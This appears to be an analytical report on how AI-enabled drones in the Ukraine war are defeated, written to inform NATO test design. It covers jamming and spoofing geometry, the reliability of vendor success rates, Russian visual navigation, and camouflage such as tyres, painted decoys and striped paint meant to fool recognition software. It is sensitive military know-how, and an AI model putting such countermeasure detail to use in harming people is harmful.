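# Ukrainian battlefield evidence on defeating AI-enabled systems and its use in NATO testing

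## What are AI-enabled drones in this war, and why do testers want evidence of their defeat?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the war in Ukraine has produced growing evidence of how AI-enabled weapons, which depend partly on trained software, fail when an enemy interferes with them. The evidence consists of strike footage, wreckage, government data and accounts from soldiers and manufacturers, and much of it is secret. NATO's 32 member states want it because they are buying similar systems and have few other ways to learn how these behave against a capable opponent. JATEC, a joint NATO–Ukraine centre in Poland, exists partly to pass on such experience.

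In this report, an AI-enabled system is a weapon, sensor or planning tool that uses a trained model for some of its tasks, such as recognising a target. In this war, these systems are mostly drones. The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using live video from its camera. Larger fixed-wing "middle strike" drones reach up to about 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of these are loitering munitions, which can search an area before they dive.

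A Ukrainian drone-platoon commander interviewed for *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) estimated that drones inflicted under 10% of casualties in 2022 and over 70% in 2025. The study was produced for the French institute Ifri with support from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the command responsible for developing the alliance's future forces. Drone production rose from tens of thousands a year in 2023 to millions in 2025.

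### One strike, function by function

To carry out a strike, a drone has to navigate to the area, keep its link to the operator, find a possible target, recognise what it is, hold a lock on it while both may be moving, and hit it. If the enemy breaks any of these six functions, the strike usually fails unless something else can take over. Most of the onboard software in this war is there to provide that backup.

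In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described how people and software divide the work on a middle-strike mission, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Before launch, planning software picks a route around known air defences and jammers. An operator then flies the drone to a chosen grid square, where the onboard computer takes over. It works out the drone's position without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images the crew loaded beforehand (visual navigation). A trained model searches the live video for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on what it recognises, and steers the dive. The ministry's account covers how the system should work and includes no failure rates.

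| Function | Who or what performs it on such a mission | How an enemy can attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | The operator at first, then software that matches camera images to stored ones | Jamming or spoofing of satellite navigation |
| Keep the link | A radio; on some other drones, a fibre-optic cable | Jamming of the radio |
| Find the target | Software that scans the video; on simpler drones, the pilot | Deception, for example nets |
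| Recognise it | A trained model; on simpler drones, the pilot | Deception, for example decoys or paint |
| Hold the lock | Software | Deception that alters how the target looks |
| Hit | Software that steers the dive | Guns, interceptor drones, physical barriers |

Parts of this technology are old. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images of the ground against stored scenes in the 1980s. The change is in the price. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a roughly $70 vision module for FPV drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* (probably autumn 2025).

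Developers usually add the software to an existing drone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes standalone software for perception, target recognition and navigation that developers can fit to various platforms. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that this involves installing a small computer and camera beside the drone's ordinary electronics. Engineers have to tune each module to a particular airframe, and crews cannot swap modules in the field. Testers should therefore be wary of applying a result from one drone to another that runs the same software.

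### Jamming, spoofing and deception

Jamming overwhelms a radio or satellite-navigation signal with stronger interference. If the control link is jammed, the pilot loses the video feed, control of the drone, or both, and if satellite navigation is jammed, the drone can no longer compute its position.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, so that a drone, for instance, miscalculates its position and flies off course. Researchers at a Kyiv defence-technology institute told Kostiuk and colleagues that new Russian antennas had made ordinary jamming of satellite navigation largely ineffective, forcing a shift towards spoofing.

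Deception means changing what a sensor sees, by decoys, paint, nets or added objects, so that the system misjudges it. It acts on the later functions in the chain: finding, recognising, holding the lock. A drone that has stopped listening to any signal is out of reach of jamming and spoofing, but it still needs its camera, which is why deception matters more as software takes over more of the flight. (Guns and interceptor drones also still work, but they work against any drone and tell a tester little about the software.)

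Fibre-optic drones can also avoid jamming, and they need no trained model to do so. Each trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, but Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%.

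### Three divisions of labour between pilot and software

The Kyiv Independent notes that people in the Ukrainian arms business often use "AI" and "autonomy" interchangeably. For testing, it matters a good deal whether a person or the software picks the target.

With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the software keeps the drone flying at that object even if the link fails. Ukrainians call this "last-mile targeting". The Kyiv Independent compares it to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera, which is a fair description of the basic version, because the software follows a patch of contrasting pixels without using a trained model. Strictly speaking, a drone with only this basic tracking is not an AI-enabled system. More advanced modules use a trained model to classify the object, which helps to keep the lock when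 a vehicle drives through shadow or a soldier moves under trees. The two kinds of module can look identical from outside but are likely to fail for different reasons, so a test that treats them as one technology will give muddled results.

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies objects in sensor data without a person pointing them out. It can run on a weapon or elsewhere. For example, Vezha, a Ukrainian system for analysing battlefield video, uses a model called Avengers to mark possible targets, which staff can pass to strike units.

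A fully autonomous drone would navigate, then find, select and attack a target without a person choosing or approving that particular target. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that this is hard with Ukraine's data because most of its footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Models trained on that footage can tell a tank from a human, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. Computing power is also a limit, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use a distant data centre and must rely on the computer it carries.

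### From June 2025 to late 2026

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2 June 2025) that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing machine vision, called the technology "raw". Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies had turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and available in quantity sooner.

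That judgement no longer holds for terminal guidance. By about autumn 2025 the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" in FPV drones, mostly for last-mile targeting. According to the journalist David Axe, AI targeting arrived on a large scale in short-range FPVs in 2025 and in middle-strike drones in 2026 (Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). Some of the apparent jump may come from different definitions, since the institute was asking about something more demanding than a pixel tracker.

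The middle-strike drones are harder to dismiss in that way. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, for the defence publisher Janes, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of these munitions in the three months to early September 2026, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The figure comes from one unnamed defence source and counts munitions used, not targets hit. But even if the true number were several times lower, the institute had not seen use on that scale in 2025.

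It is less clear which of the three divisions of labour applies to the Hornet. According to Janes's reference data, it detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously, which goes well beyond holding a lock that a pilot has set. Writing in February 2026, before the surge, Kostiuk and colleagues found that human operators kept control of lethal decisions. Neither the defence ministry nor Rozouvan says whether an operator approves the target before a middle-strike drone dives.

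There is less evidence of full autonomy, and people disagree about what would qualify. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published in early 2026, drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. The interviewees agreed that each capability was available separately but that nobody had combined them all in one reliable weapon. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was still missing. But in 2025 her institute had relayed a report that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that selected their own targets and did not need an operator to authorise strikes.

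On 6 July 2026, a small Russian winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, calls the targeting system experimental. Ukrainian investigators who studied this and other wrecks believe that soldiers programmed only the approximate destination, and that the software then recognised objects such as propane tanks and steered at them. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* gives their reasoning. Bondar told the Times that the Nvidia computing modules in the drone were the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI. This interpretation comes from one side in the war, though the Times photographed the hardware. Whether such a weapon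 is "fully" autonomous depends on whether naming a petrol station counts as choosing the target.

In 2026, terminal guidance to a target the operator has selected is common at the front. At least one family of Ukrainian middle-strike drones makes heavy use of automatic target recognition. Weapons that choose their own targets have appeared in trials and in a few documented attacks. The weapons specialist McAuliffe (2026) judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that they did not yet dominate the battlefield as of September. No public count of these systems exists for either army.

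### What testers do, and what they are missing

Testers have to decide which enemy equipment, enemy behaviour and conditions to reproduce in a test or exercise, including the kinds of jamming, decoys, tactics and weather. This set is called the threat portrayal, and the people and equipment that play the enemy are called the opposing force. A system will pass the test if the portrayal leaves out what would have defeated it.

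Developers and testers use these tools in three kinds of events, each with a different purpose. In a developer's trial, a company checks whether its design works and fixes problems as they arise. The Kyiv Independent describes one in western Ukraine, where a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car and a cheap attack drone used the pictures to find the same car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. That finding is useful, but the trial didn't test the drone against an opponent.

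An acquisition test helps a government decide whether to buy a system. It measures the system against stated requirements, ideally with ordinary soldiers operating it instead of the company's engineers, and a bad result can delay or stop the purchase. A training exercise uses an opposing force to improve the commanders and units taking part. If that force wins, the reason may be poor tactics rather than the equipment. In practice, these kinds of events can overlap. In July 2026, a Hornet flew at a demonstration in California that was part of a US Marine training exercise, but a successful launch there does not replace an acquisition test.

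Testers want evidence of defeat partly because companies advertise their successes. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press a model that labelled images of Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty. That percentage is the model's own score for each image and does not measure how often it is right in combat. In the same article, an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see.

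Failures of trained models are also hard to predict from their design. Their accuracy usually drops under distribution shift, when the data they receive in use differs from their training data. Snow can cause this shift, and an enemy can also cause it deliberately. Stepanenko says that Russian forces repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025. Testers who haven't heard of such a tactic have no particular reason to include it in their tests.

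A test range could reproduce the tyres fairly easily once somebody knew about them, but it lacks the opponent who thought of them. Test designers normally fix the threat in advance because they need to repeat a run and compare the results. In combat they have no such control, and often no reliable record of why a drone missed. But a real enemy has every incentive to look for the weakest function in the chain and, when Ukraine repairs that one, to look for the next.

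Kostiuk and colleagues describe how each side adapted to the other. In spring 2022 Ukrainian units used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns from 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers and remote antennas. FPV attack drones arrived in early 2023, and over that year jammers shrank from multi-ton vehicles to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. Fibre-optic drones got round the jammers in 2024. Machine learning spread in 2025, and by mid-2026, Euromaidan Press reports, Russian crews were painting vehicles in zebra-like stripes that experts believe are meant to confuse the recognition software. In about four years, the target of countermeasures had moved from the drone's radio link to its camera. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons can go out of date "within weeks", while a formal acquisition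 test can take months just to plan.

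## How do jamming and spoofing defeat drones, and what does onboard autonomy change?

A radio receiver can pick out a signal only if it is strong enough compared with everything else arriving on the same frequency. A jammer adds interference on that frequency, so it can block the operator's signal without damaging the drone or breaking a code. It doesn't need a more powerful transmitter than the operator's because it is usually closer to the drone. As an attack drone nears its target, the operator is kilometres behind it and the jammer may be only a few hundred metres ahead.

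### Why the control link fails near the target

In free space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. Let D be the distance from the operator to the drone and d the distance from the jammer to the drone. If both transmit on the same frequency with equal effective power (the power sent towards the drone, after allowing for the antenna), the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone is

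J/S = (D/d)²

With the operator 10 km away and the jammer 0.5 km away, D/d is 20, so the jamming arrives 400 times stronger than the control signal. Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm), so this one is 26 dB. In the table, the operator stays at 10 km and only the jammer's distance changes.

| Distance from jammer to drone | Jamming-to-signal ratio | In decibels |
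|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 25 | 14 dB |
| 1 km | 100 | 20 dB |
| 0.5 km | 400 | 26 dB |
| 0.3 km | about 1,100 | 30 dB |

If the two powers differ, the ratio changes in proportion. A jammer at 0.5 km with a hundredth of the operator's effective power would still produce a signal four times stronger than the operator's, which helps explain why jammers weighing a few kilograms were worth carrying.

Real jammers have a shorter range than the formula suggests. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. At equal power in free space, a jammer's signal would be stronger than the control signal from the halfway point, about 5 km out. The real range is probably shorter because small jammers are weaker, sit close to the ground and have to divide their power among many channels.

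The formula also describes only the control link, whose receiver is on the drone. Video goes to a receiver beside the pilot, who is about as far from the jammer as from the drone, so at equal power the ratio there is close to one. A jammer beside the target therefore disrupts the video much less than the controls, and the pilot may still have a clear view from a drone that no longer responds.

A hill between the jammer and the drone weakens the jamming, but the ground often blocks the operator's signal when the drone dives at the end of an attack. When a drone flies low over flat ground, reflections partly cancel the direct wave, and received power can fall with roughly the fourth power of distance. If the jammer's and operator's signals both faded this way, the ratio in the worked example would be 160,000, or 52 dB.

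Antennas and receivers can offset much of the jammer's advantage. An antenna on the drone that picked up 20 dB less from the jammer's direction would cut the jamming from 400 times the strength of the control signal to 4 times. If the link also hopped among a hundred channels and the jammer could not follow it, the jammer would have to spread its power across all of them. Only a hundredth of the jamming would then fall on the channel in use, a further reduction of 20 dB. Together, the two measures would leave the control signal 25 times stronger than the jamming. A claim that a drone "survived jamming" therefore means very little unless the tester also records the distances, heights, powers and channels involved.

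The position of the jammers also matters. In summer 2024, the chief executive of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, complained that Russia had placed jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, so crews struggled to keep a connection soon after launch. Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, acknowledged that friendly jamming also frequently disrupts Ukrainian drones.

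Crews respond to jamming by looking for frequencies the enemy has missed. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an analyst in Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, said that when a pilot loses control ten minutes into a flight, the unit examines the frequency, altitude and route. It collects such cases over time and tells pilots which channels still work. He added that many Russian systems now cover almost all frequencies.

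The effectiveness of jamming can change within weeks, so a success rate is of little use to a tester without a date. *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues, 2025) relays counts by Russian drone operators, who saw about 70 Ukrainian FPV drones between 28 and 30 May 2025 and stopped nine by jamming, then saw 50 between 30 May and 6 June and again stopped nine. The overall rate was 15%, whereas a Russian military blogger claimed that the same systems and tactics had recently stopped 90%. The blogger was arguing for new equipment, and the counts don't separate radio-controlled drones from fibre-optic ones, which no jammer could have stopped.

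### Losing satellite navigation, or believing a false position

Satellite navigation is easier to jam than a control link because the satellites orbit about 20,000 km up. If a jammer 10 km from the drone has the same effective power as a satellite, the formula gives a jamming signal about 4 million times (66 dB) stronger than the satellite's. The satellite signal reaches the ground weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise. The receiver can still recover it by comparing it with its own copy of the pattern each satellite transmits, but strong interference prevents this.

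A drone that loses the signal can fall back on inertial navigation, which adds up readings from accelerometers and gyroscopes to estimate how far it has moved. Small errors accumulate, and an uncorrected acceleration error of a thousandth of gravity puts the position estimate off by about 1.8 km after ten minutes. Inertial navigation may be accurate enough to leave a narrow jammed area, but not to hit a building at the end of a long flight.

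A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a spoofer can shift the calculated position a long way by sending false signals with slightly wrong timing. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, and the autopilot can switch to a backup. But a spoofed receiver reports a position that looks normal, so unless the software compares it with another sensor, the autopilot won't switch, and even a drone with an excellent backup can fly to the wrong place.

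Some antennas protect against strong interference by combining several elements to cancel signals from particular directions. Russia's long-range Geran attack drones, which began as copies of the Iranian Shahed, use this general kind of protection. For example, Ukrainian military intelligence found a jam-resistant satellite receiver called Kometa-M12 in the jet-powered Geran-5, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Begin Using New Geran-5 Version With Autonomous Optical Navigation* (2026). A spoofed signal need not be much stronger than a genuine one, so it may get past an antenna built to cancel strong interference. This could be why the Kyiv researchers whom Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed saw a shift towards spoofing.

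In 24 Kanal's *Не реагує на РЕБ* (December 2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, says that powerful systems around Kyiv deprive incoming long-range drones of satellite navigation. When Russia began steering drones live by radio against bridges, warehouses and petrol stations, he says, Ukraine added another ring of jamming to break those links. He doesn't say whether the systems jam the satellite signals or spoof them, so his account cannot show how much spoofing contributes.

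The jammed drones circle in search of a connection, which gives mobile air-defence crews more time to shoot them down. But 24 Kanal also reports that Russian drones, disoriented by the jamming, attack almost at random, and that autonomous guidance makes their paths unpredictable, with hits on civilian buildings. A test that records only "mission failed" would miss where the drone goes afterwards, which matters when it carries explosives over a city.

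### Fibre-optic control

Jammers cannot block a drone's control link when it runs through a fibre-optic cable. Armies have used the same idea in wire-guided missiles for decades, but the Institute for the Study of War found that from mid-2024 fibre-optic drones let Russian forces strike armoured equipment precisely despite jamming.

The cable can add considerable weight. Stepanenko and colleagues write that in June 2025 Beskrestnov shared footage that reportedly showed a Chinese-made coil 50 km long and weighing 3.8 kg. The coil outweighs the 3 kg warhead on one Russian attack drone the institute described that spring. Each kilogram of cable leaves less lifting capacity for the explosive or the battery, and the drone becomes useless if the cable is cut.

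A fibre-controlled drone also still needs a human pilot, with the usual limits of training, fatigue and number, because fibre protects only the connection. Jamming is a poor test of such a drone, and testers would learn nothing from a good result about any recognition software on board.

### Terminal guidance and the 70–80% figure

With autonomous terminal guidance, a drone's link to its pilot no longer has to last until impact. CSIS describes one widely used Ukrainian module, the VGI-9. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot can switch to a mode that holds its height, speed and direction so it can fly through the jammed area. If the link still works after the drone locks onto its target, the pilot can make small corrections.

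Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video of one such attack, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The drone loses its signal several times early in the clip. After 56 seconds the screen shows that the system is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target, and six seconds later the drone has locked on and is attacking without further input. The clip shows that the sequence can work after interference, but one successful attack is not enough to establish how often it does. The Russians could apparently watch the pilot's video, which is a separate weakness.

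The most frequently quoted success rates come from a March 2025 CSIS study, which reports that around 10 to 20% of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% succeed with it. By autonomous navigation, CSIS mainly means guidance on the final approach. It based the figures on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. The study cites no flight logs or controlled trial for the figures, and some of those companies have an interest in a high one.

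CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% is an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. It also reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30 to 50% of missions, so the same guidance would improve their results by 1.4 to 2.7 times. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making an average pilot nearly as good as an expert, and less of it from defeating jammers.

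CSIS also reports that crews need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are probably the same estimate restated, not separate evidence, because a 75% success rate works out to an average of 1.3 drones per hit, and a 12% rate to about eight.

Operators count a hit within what they call a "reasonable radius" as a success, so a strike on a tank may count even if it misses the vulnerable part. CSIS also doesn't specify whether the 70–80% success rate includes drones that lost their link before the pilot could lock on. If a third of the drones never reached that point and three-quarters of the rest hit, a developer could honestly report 75%, even though only 50% of all the drones sent had hit.

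This is why the distance at which a drone can lock on matters. CSIS found from its interviews that the range of target-recognition software had increased from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. One manufacturer, ZIR System, claims a range of 1 km for its own module, with autonomous flight for up to 3 km.

If the software locks on at 300 metres, the drone is already at the edge of the 200–300 metre jamming zone around a protected vehicle. At 1 km, the link faces jamming about 11 times weaker, by the formula above, and a drone flying at 100 km/h is still 25 seconds from the 300-metre mark. Software that can lock on only at short range loses most of its protection against jamming, however well it steers afterwards.

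There is good reason to doubt that most drones reached those distances in 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" told an interviewer in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. He also reported trouble following moving targets and getting quadcopters close enough to begin the guided phase. Fixed-wing drones did better. But the makers of the VGI-9 and ZIR modules advertise hits on vehicles moving at up to 80 and 64 km/h respectively.

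These accounts may describe different cameras and targets, and equipment has improved since, but they agree that drones are most vulnerable before they lock onto a target. Someone still has to fly the drone to where its camera can see the target, and jammers along the front line can disrupt that part of the flight. Testers could learn more from the share of drones that achieve a lock than from the share of locked drones that hit.

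### The V2U and its single satellite receiver

Terminal guidance usually covers only the last kilometre or so. To cross a wide jammed area, a drone needs another way to find its position, which visual navigation can provide. CSIS reports that Ukrainian long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border, and that some follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. At the time of the study, the Lyutyi, one of the best known of these drones, still relied mainly on a human operator for its final approach.

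The Russian V2U drone attracted attention because it seemed to go further. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) published an examination of the drone, which Russian forces were using near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine. HUR considered its main feature to be the ability to search for and select targets on its own, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). A Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor runs the software. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also lists a high-quality camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

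Investigators found only one satellite-navigation module, and some reports drew stronger conclusions from it than a single part seems to justify. Ukrainska Pravda reported that the finding "likely indicates" that Russia is moving away from satellite navigation because Ukrainian electronic warfare works so well. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* kept "likely" but said Russia was abandoning satellite navigation. The bulletin by Stepanenko and colleagues omitted "likely" and said HUR had assessed that Russian forces "gave up" on satellite navigation.

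The inference is reasonable up to a point. An ordinary single receiver lacks the protection of a multi-element antenna, so the V2U's designers don't seem to have spent much on keeping satellite navigation working under jamming. They also fitted a camera and a capable computer, which HUR presumes are for visual navigation. But if they had given up on satellite navigation, they would have had little reason to install a receiver. They may have wanted a cheap backup for places without jamming, or chosen a single receiver to save money and weight.

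Later Russian weapons suggest a move towards combining navigation methods. According to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, HUR said publicly in October 2026 that the upgraded Geran-4 uses visual navigation alongside satellite and inertial systems. This shows that Russia as a whole had not dropped satellite navigation, but it doesn't disprove HUR's reading of the V2U, because the Geran-4 is a larger drone with a different task.

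The V2U also keeps a radio connection through a modem that works with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card. Stepanenko and colleagues report that a pilot can use the mobile network to fly it like an FPV drone. This avoids the frequencies that ordinary drone jammers cover, but makes the link depend on mobile coverage and a Ukrainian-controlled network. The autonomous functions would matter most when that link failed. HUR examined the hardware but published no success rate, so how well those functions work without the link is unknown.

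### Susanin, bad weather and darkness

In autumn 2026 visual navigation reached Russia's fast, mass-produced long-range drones. On 27 September Militarnyi cited a monitoring channel's report, not officially confirmed, that a new Geran-5 could navigate by images of the ground. HUR confirmed the system, called Susanin, on 5 October. Beskrestnov says that ordinary Google images can serve as reference pictures for basic orientation, and that smaller Russian drones, including the V2U and the Lancet, had already used similar technology.

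The unit that does a similar job in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg, according to AIN, while a modern version can run on a computer the size of a credit card. Beskrestnov expects low-cost cruise missiles with such systems to appear in 2027.

Accounts of Susanin's accuracy differ. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, writes that the system keeps the weapon accurate when satellite signals are jammed, including in the final stage of its approach. Three weeks later, Beskrestnov called the system still imperfect and imprecise, and 24 Kanal described it as in field trials. Kryzhanivska's account follows HUR's examination of the weapon, while Beskrestnov was commenting on attacks, so his view is probably the better guide to current performance. Neither gives an error in metres.

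Better evidence may not become public soon. Beskrestnov has asked Ukrainians not to publish videos of impacts because the footage could help Russia improve its recognition software, according to h.ua's *Росія розробляє оптичну та магнітну навігацію для дронів* (2026).

Kyrylo Lyukov, who heads the drone technology department at a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, told Matthew Loh of Business Insider (October 2026) that Susanin needs a suitable combination of height and speed and favourable weather. Cloud, rain and fog can block the camera's view of the ground. Because Susanin only determines the drone's position, it also cannot find a vehicle that has moved since the planners chose the target. This limits the drone mostly to fixed targets, which are what Russia uses the Geran against anyway.

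According to Lyukov, there is no electronic defence against Susanin yet, though blinding its camera might work one day. Until then Ukraine would have to shoot the drones down, and at 450 km/h or more they outrun ordinary interceptor drones. But Kryzhanivska writes that Ukraine already has some countermeasures. The two may mean different things by "countermeasures", since guns and missiles can stop a drone without affecting its navigation.

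Even when the camera has a clear view of the ground, snow can hide field edges and small roads that appear in a summer reference image. This would leave a system that matches the two images with fewer features to compare. CSIS lists snow, fog, rain and night among the conditions that degrade optical and infrared sensors, but it is discussing target recognition. Neither Lyukov nor Beskrestnov mentions snow in his remarks on Susanin, so any loss of accuracy over a winter landscape remains an inference. Testers could measure it fairly easily by flying the same route in summer and winter with the same summer reference images.

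Darkness doesn't necessarily stop visual navigation, because street lamps can trace a road across an otherwise dark landscape. In October an adviser to Ukraine's president warned that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force the country to reconsider its lighting, starting with roads and highways (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). A trial that used only a blacked-out range would give a poor idea of how such a drone performs over a lit city.

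Russia is already looking for a sensor that cloud and darkness don't affect. In October 2026, researchers in a Ukrainian government office showed a reporter a magnetometer they had found in a Geran a week or two earlier (Laichter, 2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*). For now its job seems modest, as h.ua, citing HUR, reports that it works with the Geran-4's inertial unit to reduce gyroscope drift. Finding a position from the Earth's magnetic field would be much more ambitious, and Russia would first need to collect a lot of magnetic survey data.

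## How are machine-vision systems deceived, and how large is the effect?

A drone that can fly through jamming and navigate by camera still has to recognise its target, and defenders can change how that target looks. They use paint, nets and tyres to make the software overlook real vehicles or aircraft, and decoys to make it accept worthless objects as targets.

Distribution shift makes both errors easier to cause. Training adjusts a model until its answers fit a large set of labelled images, but it doesn't teach the model what a truck is for or which of its features are essential. If nearly every truck in the images is plain green, the model may rely on colour as much as on wheels. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that an algorithm learns to connect colours, patterns, textures and gradients with a label. In Ukraine,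 forest-green paint and the Russian "Z" symbol would be obvious examples. A crew that paints over them creates a distribution shift because the vehicle no longer resembles the training images as closely.

A model's average score can hide a large drop in detection of some targets. For example, a detector might find 90% of plain trucks but only 50% of striped ones. If one truck in twenty is striped, it still finds 88% of all trucks, but it would find only half the trucks in a convoy where all of them are striped.

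### Tyres, painted outlines and decoys

Russia began laying old tyres on its bombers in about August 2023, according to *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026). A satellite image from 28 August that year shows a Tu-95MS at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and along the top of its fuselage. The practice therefore began almost two years before Operation Spiderweb, and the tyres that Stepanenko linked to that attack were probably a later use of it.

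Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, made the most authoritative public remark about the tyres in September 2024. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation that Russia meant to confuse the seekers on Ukrainian missiles and drones. Moore was well placed to know how such models behave, but she mentioned the tyres as an unclassified example in a wider discussion of AI and data. She didn't name a model, give an error rate or describe a weapon that had missed.

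The tyres could also affect two different kinds of guidance. An image-matching seeker compares its view with a stored picture of the target, so a planner might solve the problem by loading a newer satellite image that includes the tyres. A trained detector has no single picture to replace, so its developers would have to retrain it on images of aircraft with tyres, or similar images. A vulnerability found in one kind of seeker would therefore be weak evidence about the other.

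Russia has also tried to cause the opposite error by painting outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, RFE/RL reports. From directly above, a flat outline can look fairly convincing because the camera gets little information about height. A lower angle reveals that it casts no shadow and hides nothing behind it, so the angle of approach probably matters a good deal.

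A decoy can be worth its cost even if it works only some of the time. If a base held ten aircraft and ten outlines, and a missile's software were half as likely to choose a given outline as a given aircraft, a third of the missiles would hit concrete. This example is hypothetical because RFE/RL gives no case of a missile striking an outline.

Non-visual information, such as fake radio traffic, can also make decoys more credible. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls being told to make a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025 because the Ukrainians knew that Russian forces were listening. If false radio traffic persuades a planner to send drones to the wrong area, even perfect recognition software will not find the real targets.

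### The striped trucks

Striped Russian trucks appeared in the last days of May 2026, while Ukrainian middle-strike drones were attacking Russian supply routes. One open-source project counted more than 60 trucks burned on two southern highways in three weeks of that month, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026). Defense Express reported a black-and-white KamAZ truck on 30 May, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. By 1 June Newdick had pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks in two patterns, one of broad, fairly straight stripes and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of each truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres.

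People quickly named the zebra paint on Russian trucks "dazzle camouflage", after the geometric patterns that Britain painted on its ships in the First World War. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, that submarine crews estimated a ship's speed and heading from visual cues such as the height of its masts. Dazzle spoiled that estimate for crews who already knew they were looking at a ship, whereas the paint on a truck has to stop software from recognising the vehicle at all. A Russian blogger said the paint was meant to fool the American-made Hornet.

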